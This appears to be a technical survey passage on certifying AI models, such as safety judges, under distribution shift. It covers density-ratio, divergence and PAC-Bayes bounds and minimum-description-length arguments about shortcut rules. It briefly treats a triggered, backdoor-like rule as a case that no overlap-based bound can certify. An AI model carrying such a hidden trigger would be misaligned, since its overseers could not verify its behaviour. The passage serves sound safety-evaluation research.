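Suppose 5% of a safety judge's training prompts are in Spanish, compared with 50% in deployment, and nothing else changes. The ratio of deployment share to training share is 10 for Spanish prompts and about 0.53 for the rest. If the judge's risk was 5% in training conditions, the bound on its risk in deployment is 10 times that, or 50%. The judge would reach this bound if it got every Spanish prompt wrong and every other prompt right.

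The best certificate for a safety judge was 16.9%. A ratio of 3 raises it to about 51%, which is no better than a coin toss, and a ratio of 6 raises it above 100%, which makes it vacuous. For MNLI and HANS, the ratio $W$ is at least 750, because pairs that contradict the word-overlap shortcut make up less than 0.07% of MNLI's training set and half of HANS. The BERT copies had a risk of about 16% on MNLI, so the bound for HANS is at least 12,000%.

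If we know the ratio for every training example, we can weight the examples by it instead of multiplying the whole training error by $W$. But Hoeffding's inequality needs a loss between 0 and 1. We therefore divide the weighted loss by $W$, apply the Occam bound, and multiply the result by $W$ again:

$$R_{D'}(h)\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,\ell(h(x_i),y_i)+W\sqrt{\frac{L(h)\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

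Weighting removes $W$ from the first term but not from the second. A short description therefore still helps, but each bit adds more to the bound. With $W=10$, the 80-bit adaptor would need 79,200 examples instead of 792 for a gap of 0.20.

The largest ratio can be enormous because of a few rare inputs. The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_D[(w(x)-1)^2]$, is less sensitive to them because it averages over all inputs. The mean of $w^2$ is $1+\chi^2$, and for a loss of 0 or 1, squaring the loss changes nothing. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

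$$R_{D'}(h)\le\sqrt{(1+\chi^2)\,R_D(h)}.$$

Suppose Spanish prompts make up 0.1% of the training distribution and 5% of deployment. Then $W=50$, and a risk of 5% gives a vacuous bound of 250%. The chi-squared version gives 41%, which is still pessimistic, since even a judge that failed on every Spanish prompt would have a deployment error of just under 10%. In the earlier case, where the share rose from 5% to 50%, the chi-squared version gives 51%, slightly worse than the simple ratio bound.

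*Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022) bounds a model's risk over all distributions within a chosen Hellinger distance of the original. This distance, in its usual scaling, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no inputs in common. The method requires almost no knowledge of the model's internals, and it gave non-vacuous bounds for a large image classifier on ImageNet, a standard image dataset. However, applying such a bound to a deployment requires showing that the deployment data lie within the chosen distance.

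### Divergence and joint error

Other bounds add a term for the shift instead of multiplying by a factor. The simplest adds the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and test distributions assign to the same set of inputs. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) explain in *A theory of learning from different domains* that this difference cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples without further assumptions. It also makes the bound looser than necessary, because it takes into account sets of inputs that have nothing to do with the models' mistakes.

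They therefore consider only the sets on which two models from a class $\mathcal H$ can disagree. Write $R_D(g,g')$ for the probability that models $g$ and $g'$ disagree on an input from $D$. The divergence term is

$$\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(D,D')=\sup_{g,g'\in\mathcal H}\left|R_{D'}(g,g')-R_D(g,g')\right|,$$

where the supremum is the largest value over all pairs of models, or the limit that the values approach. For every model $h$ in the class,

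$$R_{D'}(h)\le R_D(h)+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(D,D')+\lambda,\qquad \lambda=\min_{g\in\mathcal H}\left[R_D(g)+R_{D'}(g)\right].$$

The joint error $\lambda$ is the combined risk of the single model that does best on both distributions together. Call that model $h^*$. The proof has three steps:

1. As with a surrogate model, the risk of $h$ on $D'$ is at most the risk of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two disagree on $D'$.
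2. Their disagreement on $D'$ exceeds their disagreement on $D$ by no more than the divergence term.
3. The two models can disagree on $D$ only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement is at most the sum of their risks on $D$.

If the source risk is 5%, the divergence term is 10% and the joint error is 4%, the bound is their sum, 19%. The source risk is unknown in practice, but a compression bound can replace it.

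Researchers can estimate the divergence without labels by training a classifier to tell inputs from the two distributions apart. If the best classifier of a suitable type misidentifies 40% of the inputs from each distribution, the divergence term is $1-0.4-0.4=0.2$. If it makes no mistakes, the term is 1 and the bound is vacuous. This is likely when the model class is powerful and the two kinds of text are recognisably different.

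A classifier that fails to distinguish training data from test data is weaker evidence, because finding the best classifier is computationally intractable for most model classes, and a poor one makes the distributions seem closer than they are. Breitholtz and Johansson note that such approximations give a lower limit on the divergence, whereas the bound needs an upper limit. The correct class of classifiers is also hard to work with, because it consists of all the disagreements between pairs of models. *Multi-Domain Adversarial Learning* (2019) points out that even Ben-David and colleagues used a simpler divergence in their experiments.

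The joint error cannot be estimated without labels from $D'$. Two target distributions can have the same inputs but opposite labels. The labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs are then the same in both cases, so any estimate based on them must be too. But a model that is always right on one target is always wrong on the other, so the joint error can be small in one case and large in the other, unless the class contains a model that reverses its answers between source and target.

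The trigger example shows how the two terms interact. If the class contains both $h$ and $h'$, the divergence term is 100%, because the two rules never disagree on $D$ and always disagree on triggered inputs. If the class contains $h'$ but no rule that is right on both distributions, the joint error is large. Either way, the bound for $h'$ is at least 100%, as it must be. In the first case, the divergence term also makes the bound for $h$ vacuous.

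Users of these bounds often assume that the joint error is small. That may be reasonable for a spam filter that moves from one user to another, since people mostly agree on what spam is. But *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves that methods that make the two distributions look alike inside the model can have an unavoidable joint error. Anyone with enough target labels to check the assumption can instead use them to compute a held-out bound for the deployed model, which holds however large the divergence is.

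Target labels can also be part of the training data. Ben-David and colleagues analyse training on a weighted error that gives weight $\alpha$ to the target examples and $1-\alpha$ to the source examples. This multiplies the two shift terms by $1-\alpha$, but the sampling gap grows. If a share $\beta$ of all examples come from the target, Hoeffding's inequality multiplies the gap by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{1-\beta}}.$$

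If 100 of 10,000 examples come from the target distribution, giving them a total weight of 0.8 removes four-fifths of the shift terms but makes the gap eight times as large. A weight of 0.1 removes only a tenth of the shift terms and makes the gap about 1.35 times as large. Because the weighting multiplies the whole gap, a model with a short description, and so a smaller gap to begin with, allows a higher weight on the few target examples.

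### PAC-Bayes bounds for a new distribution

The largest disagreement between any two models in a class may involve models that training would never produce. Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation*, replace it with the average disagreement between two models drawn from the posterior $Q$. For a task with two labels, they split the average risk into

$$R_D(Q)=\tfrac12 d_D(Q)+e_D(Q).$$

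Here $d_D(Q)$ is the probability that the two models disagree, in which case exactly one is wrong, and $e_D(Q)$ is the probability that both are wrong. If each model errs on 10% of inputs and both err on 6%, they disagree on 8%. Half the disagreement rate plus the joint error rate is $4\%+6\%=10\%$, which is each model's error rate.

Subtracting this equation for $D$ from the same equation for $D'$ gives their first bound:

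$$R_{D'}(Q)\le R_D(Q)+\tfrac12\left|d_{D'}(Q)-d_D(Q)\right|+\left|e_{D'}(Q)-e_D(Q)\right|.$$

The middle term can be computed without labels and is never larger than the divergence term of Ben-David and colleagues. The last term requires target labels, but Germain and colleagues assume it is small and neglect it in practice. Their bound doesn't help with the certificates for safety judges, because those put all the posterior probability on one model. With only one model there can be no disagreement, so the middle term is zero and the last term is the difference between the model's risks on the old and new data. The bound then shows only that the new risk is at most the old risk plus the difference between them.

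Their second bound uses density ratios:

$$R_{D'}(Q)\le\tfrac12 d_{D'}(Q)+\beta_q\,e_D(Q)^{1-1/q}+\eta.$$

A larger $q$ makes $\beta_q$ weight large ratios more heavily. At $q=2$, $\beta_q$ is $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$, and as $q$ goes to infinity it approaches the largest ratio, $W$. The term $\eta$ covers inputs that cannot occur under $D$. Germain and colleagues define it as the probability of such inputs under $D'$ times the worst risk of any model in the class on those inputs. Without labels for these inputs, we have to assume that the worst risk is 100%.

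This bound measures disagreement on the new inputs and multiplies only the joint mistakes by the density ratio. Suppose the models have an average risk of 5% on $D$ but are both wrong on 1% of inputs. If they disagree on 20% of the new inputs and $W=10$, the bound is half the disagreement plus ten times the joint error, or $10\%+10\%=20\%$, compared with 50% from the simple ratio. The improvement depends on the models making different mistakes. For a single model, the bound reduces to $W$ times the risk or to the chi-squared version, plus $\eta$.

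Germain and colleagues add the usual KL divergence between posterior and prior to compute either bound from samples. In the second bound, the density ratio also multiplies part of this complexity term. *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners* (Sicilia, Atwell and colleagues, 2022) extended PAC-Bayes adaptation bounds to more than two labels and proposed ways to approximate the divergences.

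### How the repaired bounds perform

Breitholtz and Johansson reviewed 25 published bounds for a new distribution without labels. Twenty-two contained a term that cannot be estimated even under covariate shift and overlap, and none of the original papers had computed its whole bound. Breitholtz and Johansson then computed four PAC-Bayes bounds on image tasks: the two by Germain and colleagues, one that uses importance weights, and one that uses a distance between the two sets of images.

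They designed the tasks to satisfy the assumptions. In one task, networks had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. The source and target both contained plain digits and digits on photographic backgrounds, but in different proportions. For example, one-twelfth of the zeros had a photographic background in the source and eleven-twelfths in the target, so the largest density ratio was about 11. The other task used chest X-rays from two datasets and had a similar ratio.

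Even under these favourable conditions, all four bounds exceeded 100% when the prior used no data. Some became non-vacuous when the prior was trained on part of the source data. The additive bound by Germain and colleagues was the tightest overall, but computing it required target labels. The importance-weighted bound was the tightest of those that needed no target labels. The multiplicative bound was generally looser because it applies the largest ratio to all joint mistakes, including those on inputs that are rarer in the target.

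Breitholtz and Johansson also asked whether the bounds could help choose a model. During training, the bound and the target error usually did not reach their lowest values at the same point. The bounds were lower for network designs that performed well, but the researchers compared only three designs and call for a more thorough study. They also assumed that the density ratios were known, which is reasonable when the experimenter mixes the data, but nobody knows the exact ratios for two large collections of real text.

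### Differences that the model cannot see

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, examine a further problem with text. Any practical density ratio is based on a numerical representation of the text, which omits some information. Some of this information was never in the text, such as who wrote or labelled it. Some is available to a human reader but is lost in the representation. If the omitted information affects the model's errors and differs between source and target, adjusting only for what the representation captures gives a biased estimate.

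The usual adjustment combines density ratios with a second model that predicts the loss. Write $\phi(x)$ for the representation of a text, $w_\phi$ for the density ratio computed from it, and $g$ for the predicted loss. The estimated target risk is

$$\mathbb{E}_{D'}\left[g(\phi(x))\right]+\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[w_\phi(x)\left(\ell(h(x),y)-g(\phi(x))\right)\right].$$

The first part of the estimate predicts the loss on the target texts. The second corrects this prediction using the prediction errors on the labelled source texts. If the predicted target loss is 20% and the weighted source losses are three percentage points higher than predicted, the estimate is 23%. Provided nothing important is omitted, the estimate is correct if either the ratios used as weights or the loss predictions are correct.

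Lin and colleagues extend a result from causal inference to limit the bias from omitted variables:

$$|\text{bias}|\le\rho\,C_Y\,C_D\,\sigma\,\nu.$$

Two of these quantities can be estimated from the data. The typical error of the loss predictor is $\sigma$, and $\nu^2$ is the mean squared density ratio, which equals $1+\chi^2$ measured on the representation. The other three depend on the omitted variables. $C_Y$ measures how much these variables would improve the loss predictions, $C_D$ measures how much they would add to the variation in the density ratio, and $\rho$ measures how closely the two effects are related. If $\sigma=0.4$, $\nu=1.5$ and $\rho C_YC_D=0.2$, the bias is at most 12 percentage points, so the estimate of 23% could be as high as 35%.

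The user has to choose a value for that product. Lin and colleagues suggest doing this by hiding some known features and measuring the effect, or by comparing the representation with a richer one. The result is a guarantee only if the value is large enough. Their method also assumes overlap for the full text and the external variables, so it does not cover a trigger that never occurs in the source.

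Lin and colleagues' main experiment used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on high-school competition problems from the MATH dataset. The targets were two altered versions from MATH-Perturb. The simple version keeps the logic of each problem and changes surface details such as the numbers, while the hard version changes the logic as well. The standard adjustment was too optimistic on both, and more so on the hard version. The worst-case bound matched the true performance at some assumed strength of the omitted variables, but they used the target labels to find that strength, so this was not a prediction.

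GPT-4.1 detected a substantial difference between the hard version and MATH, but most of the simpler representations, including BERT and RoBERTa, gave values of $\nu^2$ close to 1, as if the two sets of problems were nearly the same. A low measured divergence can therefore mean that the representation does not capture a change, even one that makes the problems much harder for the model.

Lin and colleagues expected the base model, GPT-4.1, to have seen MATH during training but not the altered problems. If it had memorised solutions, its good results on MATH depended partly on whether a problem was in the training data, which cannot be inferred from the problem's wording. The optimistic estimates could reflect this contamination as well as the change in logic.

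In further experiments, Lin and colleagues trained small linear models to minimise the worst-case bound. They generated labels for product reviews from ten known features, then hid a random subset of those features in each of 100 runs. The advantage over standard adjustment grew with the importance of the hidden features. On two real datasets, moderate pessimism improved target performance, but too much made it worse. The best value of $\rho C_YC_D$ was about 0.8 for predicting how positive a sentence seems to readers and about 0.06 for detecting hate speech on a different social network, so no single default would have suited both tasks.

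### Which shifts a bound can cover

A bound can cover a change in how often familiar inputs occur if their labels stay the same and the density ratio has a known upper limit. Deployment logs may show how the mix of languages, topics or prompt lengths has changed. But the ratio of a category's share in deployment to its share in training limits $W$ only if the inputs within each category have the same distribution as before. If Spanish prompts in deployment also contain new slang, the true density ratio for some of them may be far higher than 10.

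The bound can also allow for a small share of unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the training distribution never produces 2% of the prompts seen in deployment, and the density ratio for the rest is at most 2. If a judge has a risk of 5% on the training distribution, its deployment risk is at most $2\times5\%+2\%=12\%$, even if it gets every unfamiliar prompt wrong.

When all the test inputs are unfamiliar, the bound is 100%. This happens when the small addition models are tested on longer numbers than they were trained on, so the bound is the same whether or not a run can add them. It also happens when the models trained on insecure code complete sentences about betrayal.

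MNLI's unfamiliar genres may also lie outside the range of the training distribution, depending on how strictly one defines that range. If they do, no bound that relies on overlap between the training and test distributions applies. The best early model was still almost as accurate on these genres as on the familiar ones, but neither its training error nor its code length could have guaranteed this.

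## Does the shortest rule that fits the training data hold beyond it?

A code fixed in advance can give any rule a short codeword, so code length alone does not guarantee that a rule holds on inputs the training distribution never produces. It might still be a good guide in practice. The method for adding two numbers is short and works for numbers of any length, whereas a table of sums is long and covers only the sums it lists. If the rule behind the data is short, a learner that searches for the shortest explanation might find it and so be correct on inputs outside the training distribution too.

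The minimum description length (MDL) learner is an idealised version of this. Given a code with lengths $L(f)$ and a set $\mathcal X$ of training inputs labelled by a true rule $f^*$, it returns the shortest rule that fits:

$$\hat f=\arg\min\{L(f): f(x)=f^*(x)\text{ for every }x\in\mathcal X\}.$$

If the labels are noisy, the learner minimises the bits for the rule plus the bits for the labels given the rule. In the noiseless case, the learned rule $\hat f$ can't be longer than the true rule $f^*$, because $f^*$ fits the data too. The zero-error bound therefore guarantees a low risk on the training distribution whenever $f^*$ is short and the sample is large, even if $\hat f$ is a different rule. On other inputs, the error depends on which rule the learner has found.

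### When the shortest rule must be right

For some kinds of rule, the shortest one that fits the training data is provably correct on longer inputs. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) proves this for finite automata, which are machines that read a string one symbol at a time, move between a fixed number of states, and accept or reject the string at the end. If the true automaton has $c$ states and the training data contain every string of up to $2c-2$ symbols, correctly labelled, then the smallest automaton that fits the data is correct on strings of every length.

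The proof relies on the fact that if two automata with at most $c$ states disagree on any string, they must disagree on one of $2c-2$ symbols or fewer. The smallest automaton that fits the training data has at most $c$ states. If it were wrong on any string, it would also be wrong on a training string, which is impossible because it fits them all.

For example, a two-state automaton can accept exactly those strings of 0s and 1s that have an odd number of 1s. Here $2c-2=2$, so the labels of the seven strings of length at most 2 are enough to identify it: the empty string, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11. The empty string is rejected, so the start state rejects. The labels of 0 and 1 show that, from the start state, a 0 leaves the machine where it is and a 1 moves it to the other state. The labels of 10 and 11 show that, from the other state, a 0 again leaves it where it is and a 1 returns it to the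 start. No other machine with one or two states fits all seven labels.

For context-free grammars, which can describe nested structures such as matched brackets, a training set with long enough strings still suffices for each grammar, but no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length from the grammar's size. If one could, we could decide whether any two grammars generate the same strings by comparing them up to that length, and mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can decide this. A short rule may therefore need very long training strings before it becomes the shortest one that fits.

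These results assume complete, noiseless data and a learner that finds the shortest rule. Even finding the smallest automaton that fits the data is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

### Networks trained to be short

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, asked whether a description-length objective would favour the correct rule in a neural network. Their task was the language $a^nb^n$, in which each string is $n$ a's followed by $n$ b's. They used LSTMs, networks that read one symbol at a time and keep a small memory. They built one by hand that counts perfectly for any $n$, then trained others with the same architecture in 3,360 configurations. The best trained network, trained only on strings up to $n=21$, was correct up to $n=72$, failed at $n=73$, and scored 77.3% on a test that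 ran to $n=1{,}500$.

To measure description length, they wrote each weight as a fraction and encoded its sign, numerator and denominator. The weight 2/5 takes 13 bits, and 123/1000 takes 37. Large whole numbers also take few bits, and the hand-built network uses weights such as 127 to keep its counter exact. L1 regularisation, a standard penalty on the absolute size of the weights, heavily penalises such values. At one setting, the L1 objective was 250 for the perfect hand-built network and 17 for the best trained one, where lower is better. The minimum description length (MDL) objective favoured the hand-built network, at about 3,900 against 5,900 for the trained one.

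Lan and colleagues also varied the perfect network's weights along two random directions. The original network had the lowest MDL score in that neighbourhood, but not the lowest L1 or L2 score (L2 penalises squared weights). This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because random changes turn round numbers into long fractions. Almost any network with round weights would therefore look like a minimum under this code, whether or not it could count.

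In a follow-up, *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) searched for networks with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates networks and keeps those with better scores. They ran it on six small languages, each time including a hand-built or previously discovered perfect network among the starting candidates. For each language, the table shows the sizes of the perfect network and the one selected by MDL, and how far the selected network's test loss was above the theoretical optimum.

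| Language | Perfect network | MDL network | MDL gap | L1 gap | L2 gap | Gap with no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a^nb^n$ | 139 bits | 139 bits | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| $a^nb^nc^n$ | 241 bits | 241 bits | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| One kind of bracket | 113 bits | 113 bits | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Two kinds of bracket | 579 bits | 327 bits | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
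| Nested sums | 967 bits | 431 bits | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| Toy English | 870 bits | 414 bits | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

MDL was the best objective in every row, but it did not always select a perfect rule. For two kinds of bracket, it selected a network that was 252 bits shorter than one with the exact rule but needed about nine more bits to encode the training data, and it did slightly worse on the test. The network for toy English gave zero probability to a symbol that can occur in a correct sentence. In both cases, the training data contained too little evidence for the exact rule to save as many bits on the data as it added to the network.

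The test also relies mostly on short strings. In the two counting languages, it includes values of $n$ up to 1,000 above the training maximum, but it weights each string by its probability, so strings with $n$ above 20 make up less than 0.1% of the total weight. In the bracket languages, the test strings have at most ten symbols, while training strings could have up to 200. The results show that MDL prevents overfitting in these small networks, but they are only weak evidence about much longer inputs.

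### Whether ordinary training finds the short solution

The fraction code changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't minimise it. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, designed a smooth description-length objective for transformers, the architecture of current language models. It gives each weight a probability distribution and penalises divergence from a shared prior, so weights clustered around a few common values take fewer bits to describe. They prove that, as the transformers grow, the lowest value of such an objective comes within a constant of the best compression any computable code can achieve.

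They tested it on the odd-or-even task above, training on strings of up to 20 symbols and testing on strings of 21 to 40. Guessing gives about 50%. Starting from random weights, a transformer trained in the usual way scored 56.4% on the longer strings and one trained with the new objective scored 60.4%, though both fitted the training data perfectly. A transformer trained with the new objective but starting from hand-set weights for the correct algorithm scored 100%.

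The weights took about 870 bits to encode when training began from hand-set values and 2.8 million when it began from random ones. The correct solution scored much better on the objective, but gradient descent did not find it. Changing the optimiser did not help, and the same problem appeared in a tiny network that only had to copy four binary inputs. So a trained network may not have learned the shortest rule, even if that rule is the right one.

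### When a shortcut is shorter

A learner that always finds the shortest rule fitting the training data can also fail beyond it. Yang and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that agrees with the true rule on every training input and has a strictly shorter description. If a shortcut exists, an MDL learner will select a different rule from the true one and be wrong wherever the two disagree.

Their first example uses the same language as Lan and colleagues, with 0s and 1s in place of a's and b's. The training data are all 31 strings of up to four symbols. Only 01 and 0011 belong to the language, and a list of those two strings can be shorter than a rule that counts. A learner that chooses the list rejects 000111 and every longer string in the language. Training on longer strings fixes this, because the list needs a new entry for every even length while the counting rule stays the same.

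In the second example, more data of the same kind do not help. The task is to decide whether two marked points in a network lie on the same cycle, exactly half its length apart. In the training data, the points are either on opposite sides of one cycle or on two separate cycles, so checking whether any path connects them gives the right answer for every example and is simpler than measuring the distance. This rule fails when the points are next to each other on one cycle.

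### Rules that depend on irrelevant context

Yang and colleagues then study how much of its earlier working a model should use at each step. Suppose a model evaluates `add(square(double(2)), 1)`, keeping only the last digit of each result. It can write that doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. A full-trace learner predicts each step from everything written so far. An isolated-context learner opens a fresh context for each subproblem, works only from that context, and passes the answer back.

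Let $x$ be a full trace and $\Pi(x)$ the part that belongs to the current subproblem. The correct next step depends only on $\Pi(x)$. A rule is invariant if its answer depends only on $\Pi(x)$. The isolated-context learner can learn only invariant rules. A full-trace learner can represent both these rules and rules that use the rest of the trace.

Let $\hat g$ be the shortest rule that fits the training data when given only $\Pi(x)$, and let $\hat f$ be a full-trace rule that also fits. Their theorem is that if $L(\hat f)<L(\hat g)$, then $\hat f$ is not invariant. The proof is by contradiction:

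1. Suppose $\hat f$ is invariant. Removing the surroundings then never changes its answer on a training trace, so $\hat f(\Pi(x))=\hat f(x)$.
2. So $\hat f$ fits the training data even when given only $\Pi(x)$.
3. But $\hat g$ is the shortest rule that does so, and $\hat f$ is shorter, which is impossible.

There must therefore be a training trace that $\hat f$ gets right, even though it gets the trace's current subproblem wrong when given that subproblem alone. $\hat f$ has learned to use the rest of the trace to get the answer.

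The theorem's condition is sufficient for this failure but not necessary. A full-trace rule needs extra bits to specify which part of the trace to read. In one of Yang and colleagues' constructions, a local rule takes one bit, but the same behaviour takes three bits as a full-trace rule. A context-dependent alternative takes two bits, so the full-trace learner selects it and fails, even though it is longer than the local rule.

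Invariance also guarantees that a rule which is correct on the training traces is correct on every trace whose current subproblem occurred in training, even if the surroundings are entirely new. Bounds based on overlap between distributions are vacuous for such traces. The invariance guarantee covers them because it assumes that the surroundings don't affect the correct answer. It does not cover new subproblems.

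### The experiment with visible and hidden traces

To test this, Yang and colleagues trained six-layer transformers with about 11 million weights to evaluate expressions like the one above. They trained from scratch on this synthetic task rather than fine-tuning a language model. On test expressions from the training distribution, both learners became nearly perfect with enough data, but the isolated-context learner needed fewer examples. They then limited the training traces to 595 tokens and tested the models on longer ones.

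| Trace length, as a multiple of 595 tokens | Only the current subproblem visible | Full trace visible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| 3 to 5 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

Most answers are single digits, so the full-trace models perform close to guessing. The isolated-context models do better because a long trace consists mostly of subproblems of familiar size. Their accuracy on the longest traces rises from 76.4% to 85.0% if we count only traces in which no context is longer than the longest in training.

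Even without shortcuts, the full-trace models could have collapsed on long traces because of how they represent position. These transformers learn a separate set of numbers for each position in the text, and training on traces of up to 595 tokens would leave the numbers for most later positions untrained. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this experiment does not identify what the models learned.

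A second experiment addresses this by planting shortcuts in the training data. In one version, an inner calculation returns a digit $z$, and the expression raises it to the fourth power and adds another number. During training, the researchers chose that number so that the final answer was always $z$. If $z=3$, the fourth power ends in 1, so they added 2. A full-trace model can copy $z$ from earlier in the trace, but an isolated-context model has no access to $z$ at the final step. When the researchers chose the added number at random, the full-trace model's accuracy fell from 100% to 7.0%, and it answered $z$ in 92.7% of cases. The isolated-context model was 87.3% accurate on the same test.

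Across six such constructions, the full-trace models scored at most 14.7% once the shortcut stopped working, while the isolated-context models scored at least 86%. The full-trace models gave the shortcut's answer in 70% to 99% of cases, which is good evidence that they had learned the shortcuts. But the researchers planted each shortcut where only those models had access to it, so the results don't show how common such shortcuts are in ordinary data. The researchers also didn't measure the description length of what either kind of model had learned.

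### Why the description language matters

Whether a rule is the shortest depends on the language used to describe it. If two programming languages are both fully general, then a program in one can run in the other with the help of an interpreter. For every rule $f$, the shortest descriptions in languages A and B therefore differ by at most a constant:

$$|L_A(f)-L_B(f)|\le c.$$

The constant $c$ depends on the languages but not on $f$ or the data. Suppose two rules both fit a million training examples perfectly and have the following lengths:

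| | Shortcut | Intended rule | MDL learner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 500 bits | 600 bits | Shortcut |
| Language B | 900 bits | 700 bits | Intended rule |

No rule's length differs by more than 400 bits between the languages. The zero-error bound for the chosen rule is about 0.03% in language A and 0.05% in language B, and both bounds approach zero with more data. But the learner always chooses the shorter rule, and more data that fit both rules will never change which one is shorter. If the two rules disagree on every input of some new kind, the language determines whether the learner gets all of those inputs right or all of them wrong.

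Yang and colleagues prove that a full-trace transformer can imitate any isolated-context transformer with a fixed number of extra layers and a constant multiple of the weights. The full-trace transformer's in-distribution bound is therefore at most a constant factor worse, apart from small terms. Hiding the surrounding context amounts to changing the description language so that rules that depend on that context have infinite length.

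Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) object more generally, in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, that no theorem connects an individual model's simplicity to good generalisation, even in-distribution. They add that calling a property "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption look like a familiar principle. The Occam bound does connect code length to risk, but it holds for any code fixed in advance, however strange. Expecting short rules to hold beyond the training data therefore means assuming that the chosen code suits the world.

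### How much evidence the training data provide

Often a shortcut fits the training data only approximately, and then the amount of data matters. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, analyse this case. Let $d(f)$ be the average number of extra bits per label that rule $f$ needs compared with the true probabilities. With $N$ examples, the total excess cost is $L(f)+N\,d(f)$. If the robust rule is longer but predicts better, an MDL learner switches to it at

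$$N=\frac{L(f_{\text{robust}})-L(f_{\text{shortcut}})}{d(f_{\text{shortcut}})-d(f_{\text{robust}})}.$$

More data can also lead a learner away from a robust rule. Suppose a still longer rule identifies the source of each example and uses quirks of that source to make predictions. With enough data, its better predictions save more bits than its extra length adds, and the learner switches to it. The learner therefore chooses the robust rule only within a range of dataset sizes. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, in which colour was a simple shortcut and small watermarks identified the source. They report that neural networks switched between these features in the order the theory predicts.

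The same reasoning gives a rough estimate for MNLI. A rule that assigns an 89% probability of entailment to all 2,419 training pairs with full word overlap needs about 1,200 bits to encode which 261 are exceptions, while a perfect rule needs none. If the two rules do equally well on all other pairs, an MDL learner selects the correct one only if its description is less than 1,200 bits longer. Adding a negation check to the overlap rule accounts for up to 133 of the exceptions. If the check misclassifies no entailments, the correct rule saves only about 710 bits.

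### How pretraining changes which rules are short

A fine-tuned model's description length is measured relative to the base model, so only the change from the base model has to be encoded. Suppose that, without pretraining, the word-overlap shortcut takes 500 bits to describe and the correct rule for entailment takes 50,000, since it has to include a good deal of English grammar. The shortcut then gives a much shorter total description of the training data. A base model that already represents who did what to whom might reduce the two lengths to 100 and 300 bits. The correct rule is then only 200 bits longer, well below the 1,200 bits it can save, so it gives the shorter total description of the same training data.

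These lengths are invented, but they point in the same direction as the results on HANS, where RoBERTa did much better than BERT after the same kind of fine-tuning. Pretraining can also shorten the wrong rule. If a base model represents a text's length or tone more readily than its truth, fine-tuning it on data where these features correlate with truth may teach it to respond to length or tone instead. Researchers therefore need to find out how readily a particular base model can use each feature, which they can estimate with probes.

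Even knowing these lengths exactly would not be enough to fully predict the outcome of fine-tuning. The 100 BERT copies shared a base model and a training set, so under any code that ignores the random seed, the shortest rule was the same for all of them. An exact MDL learner with a fixed way of breaking ties would have returned that rule every time, but the copies behaved very differently from one another on HANS.

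## Does measured description length predict what carries over to new data?

Before fine-tuning a base model, researchers can measure how many bits it needs to learn each of two rules that fit the same data. If the model usually adopts the rule that takes fewer bits, the measurement predicts what it will do on inputs where the rules give different answers. Other researchers count all the bits a model absorbs from its training data, and expect models that absorb more to do better on unfamiliar tasks. Experiments give some support to both ideas, even though a low bit count is a good sign under the first and a bad sign under the second.

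### Measuring how easily a model can use a feature

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some feature of a text, such as whether a word is a noun, from a language model's internal representations. Researchers usually report a probe's accuracy, but a probe with enough training data can become accurate by learning the task itself, even if the representations do little to make the task easier.

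In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to assign one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each of 950,028 words. In a control task, each distinct word had a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 302,000 bits to encode and the real ones took 173,000.

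These lengths come from prequential coding, with the probe encoding the labels. A probe that needs most of the data to become accurate therefore gives a long code, even if it ends up very accurate. On ELMo's next layer, the probe scored 97.5% on the real tags and 91.9% on the random ones, but the random tags took more than five times as many bits to encode. Voita and Titov also tried a code that describes the probe's weights first and then the labels, and it gave similar results.

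In minimum description length (MDL) probing, a feature is more extractable if its code is shorter. Despite the name, the measured length may be far from the minimum.

### Which of two features a model will use

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, used MDL to predict which features a fine-tuned model would rely on. They wanted to explain why BERT relies on word overlap on HANS even though probes can recover who did what to whom from its representations with over 90% accuracy. They hypothesised that whether a model uses the shortcut or the intended feature depends on how extractable each one is, and on how often the fine-tuning data show that the shortcut is unreliable.

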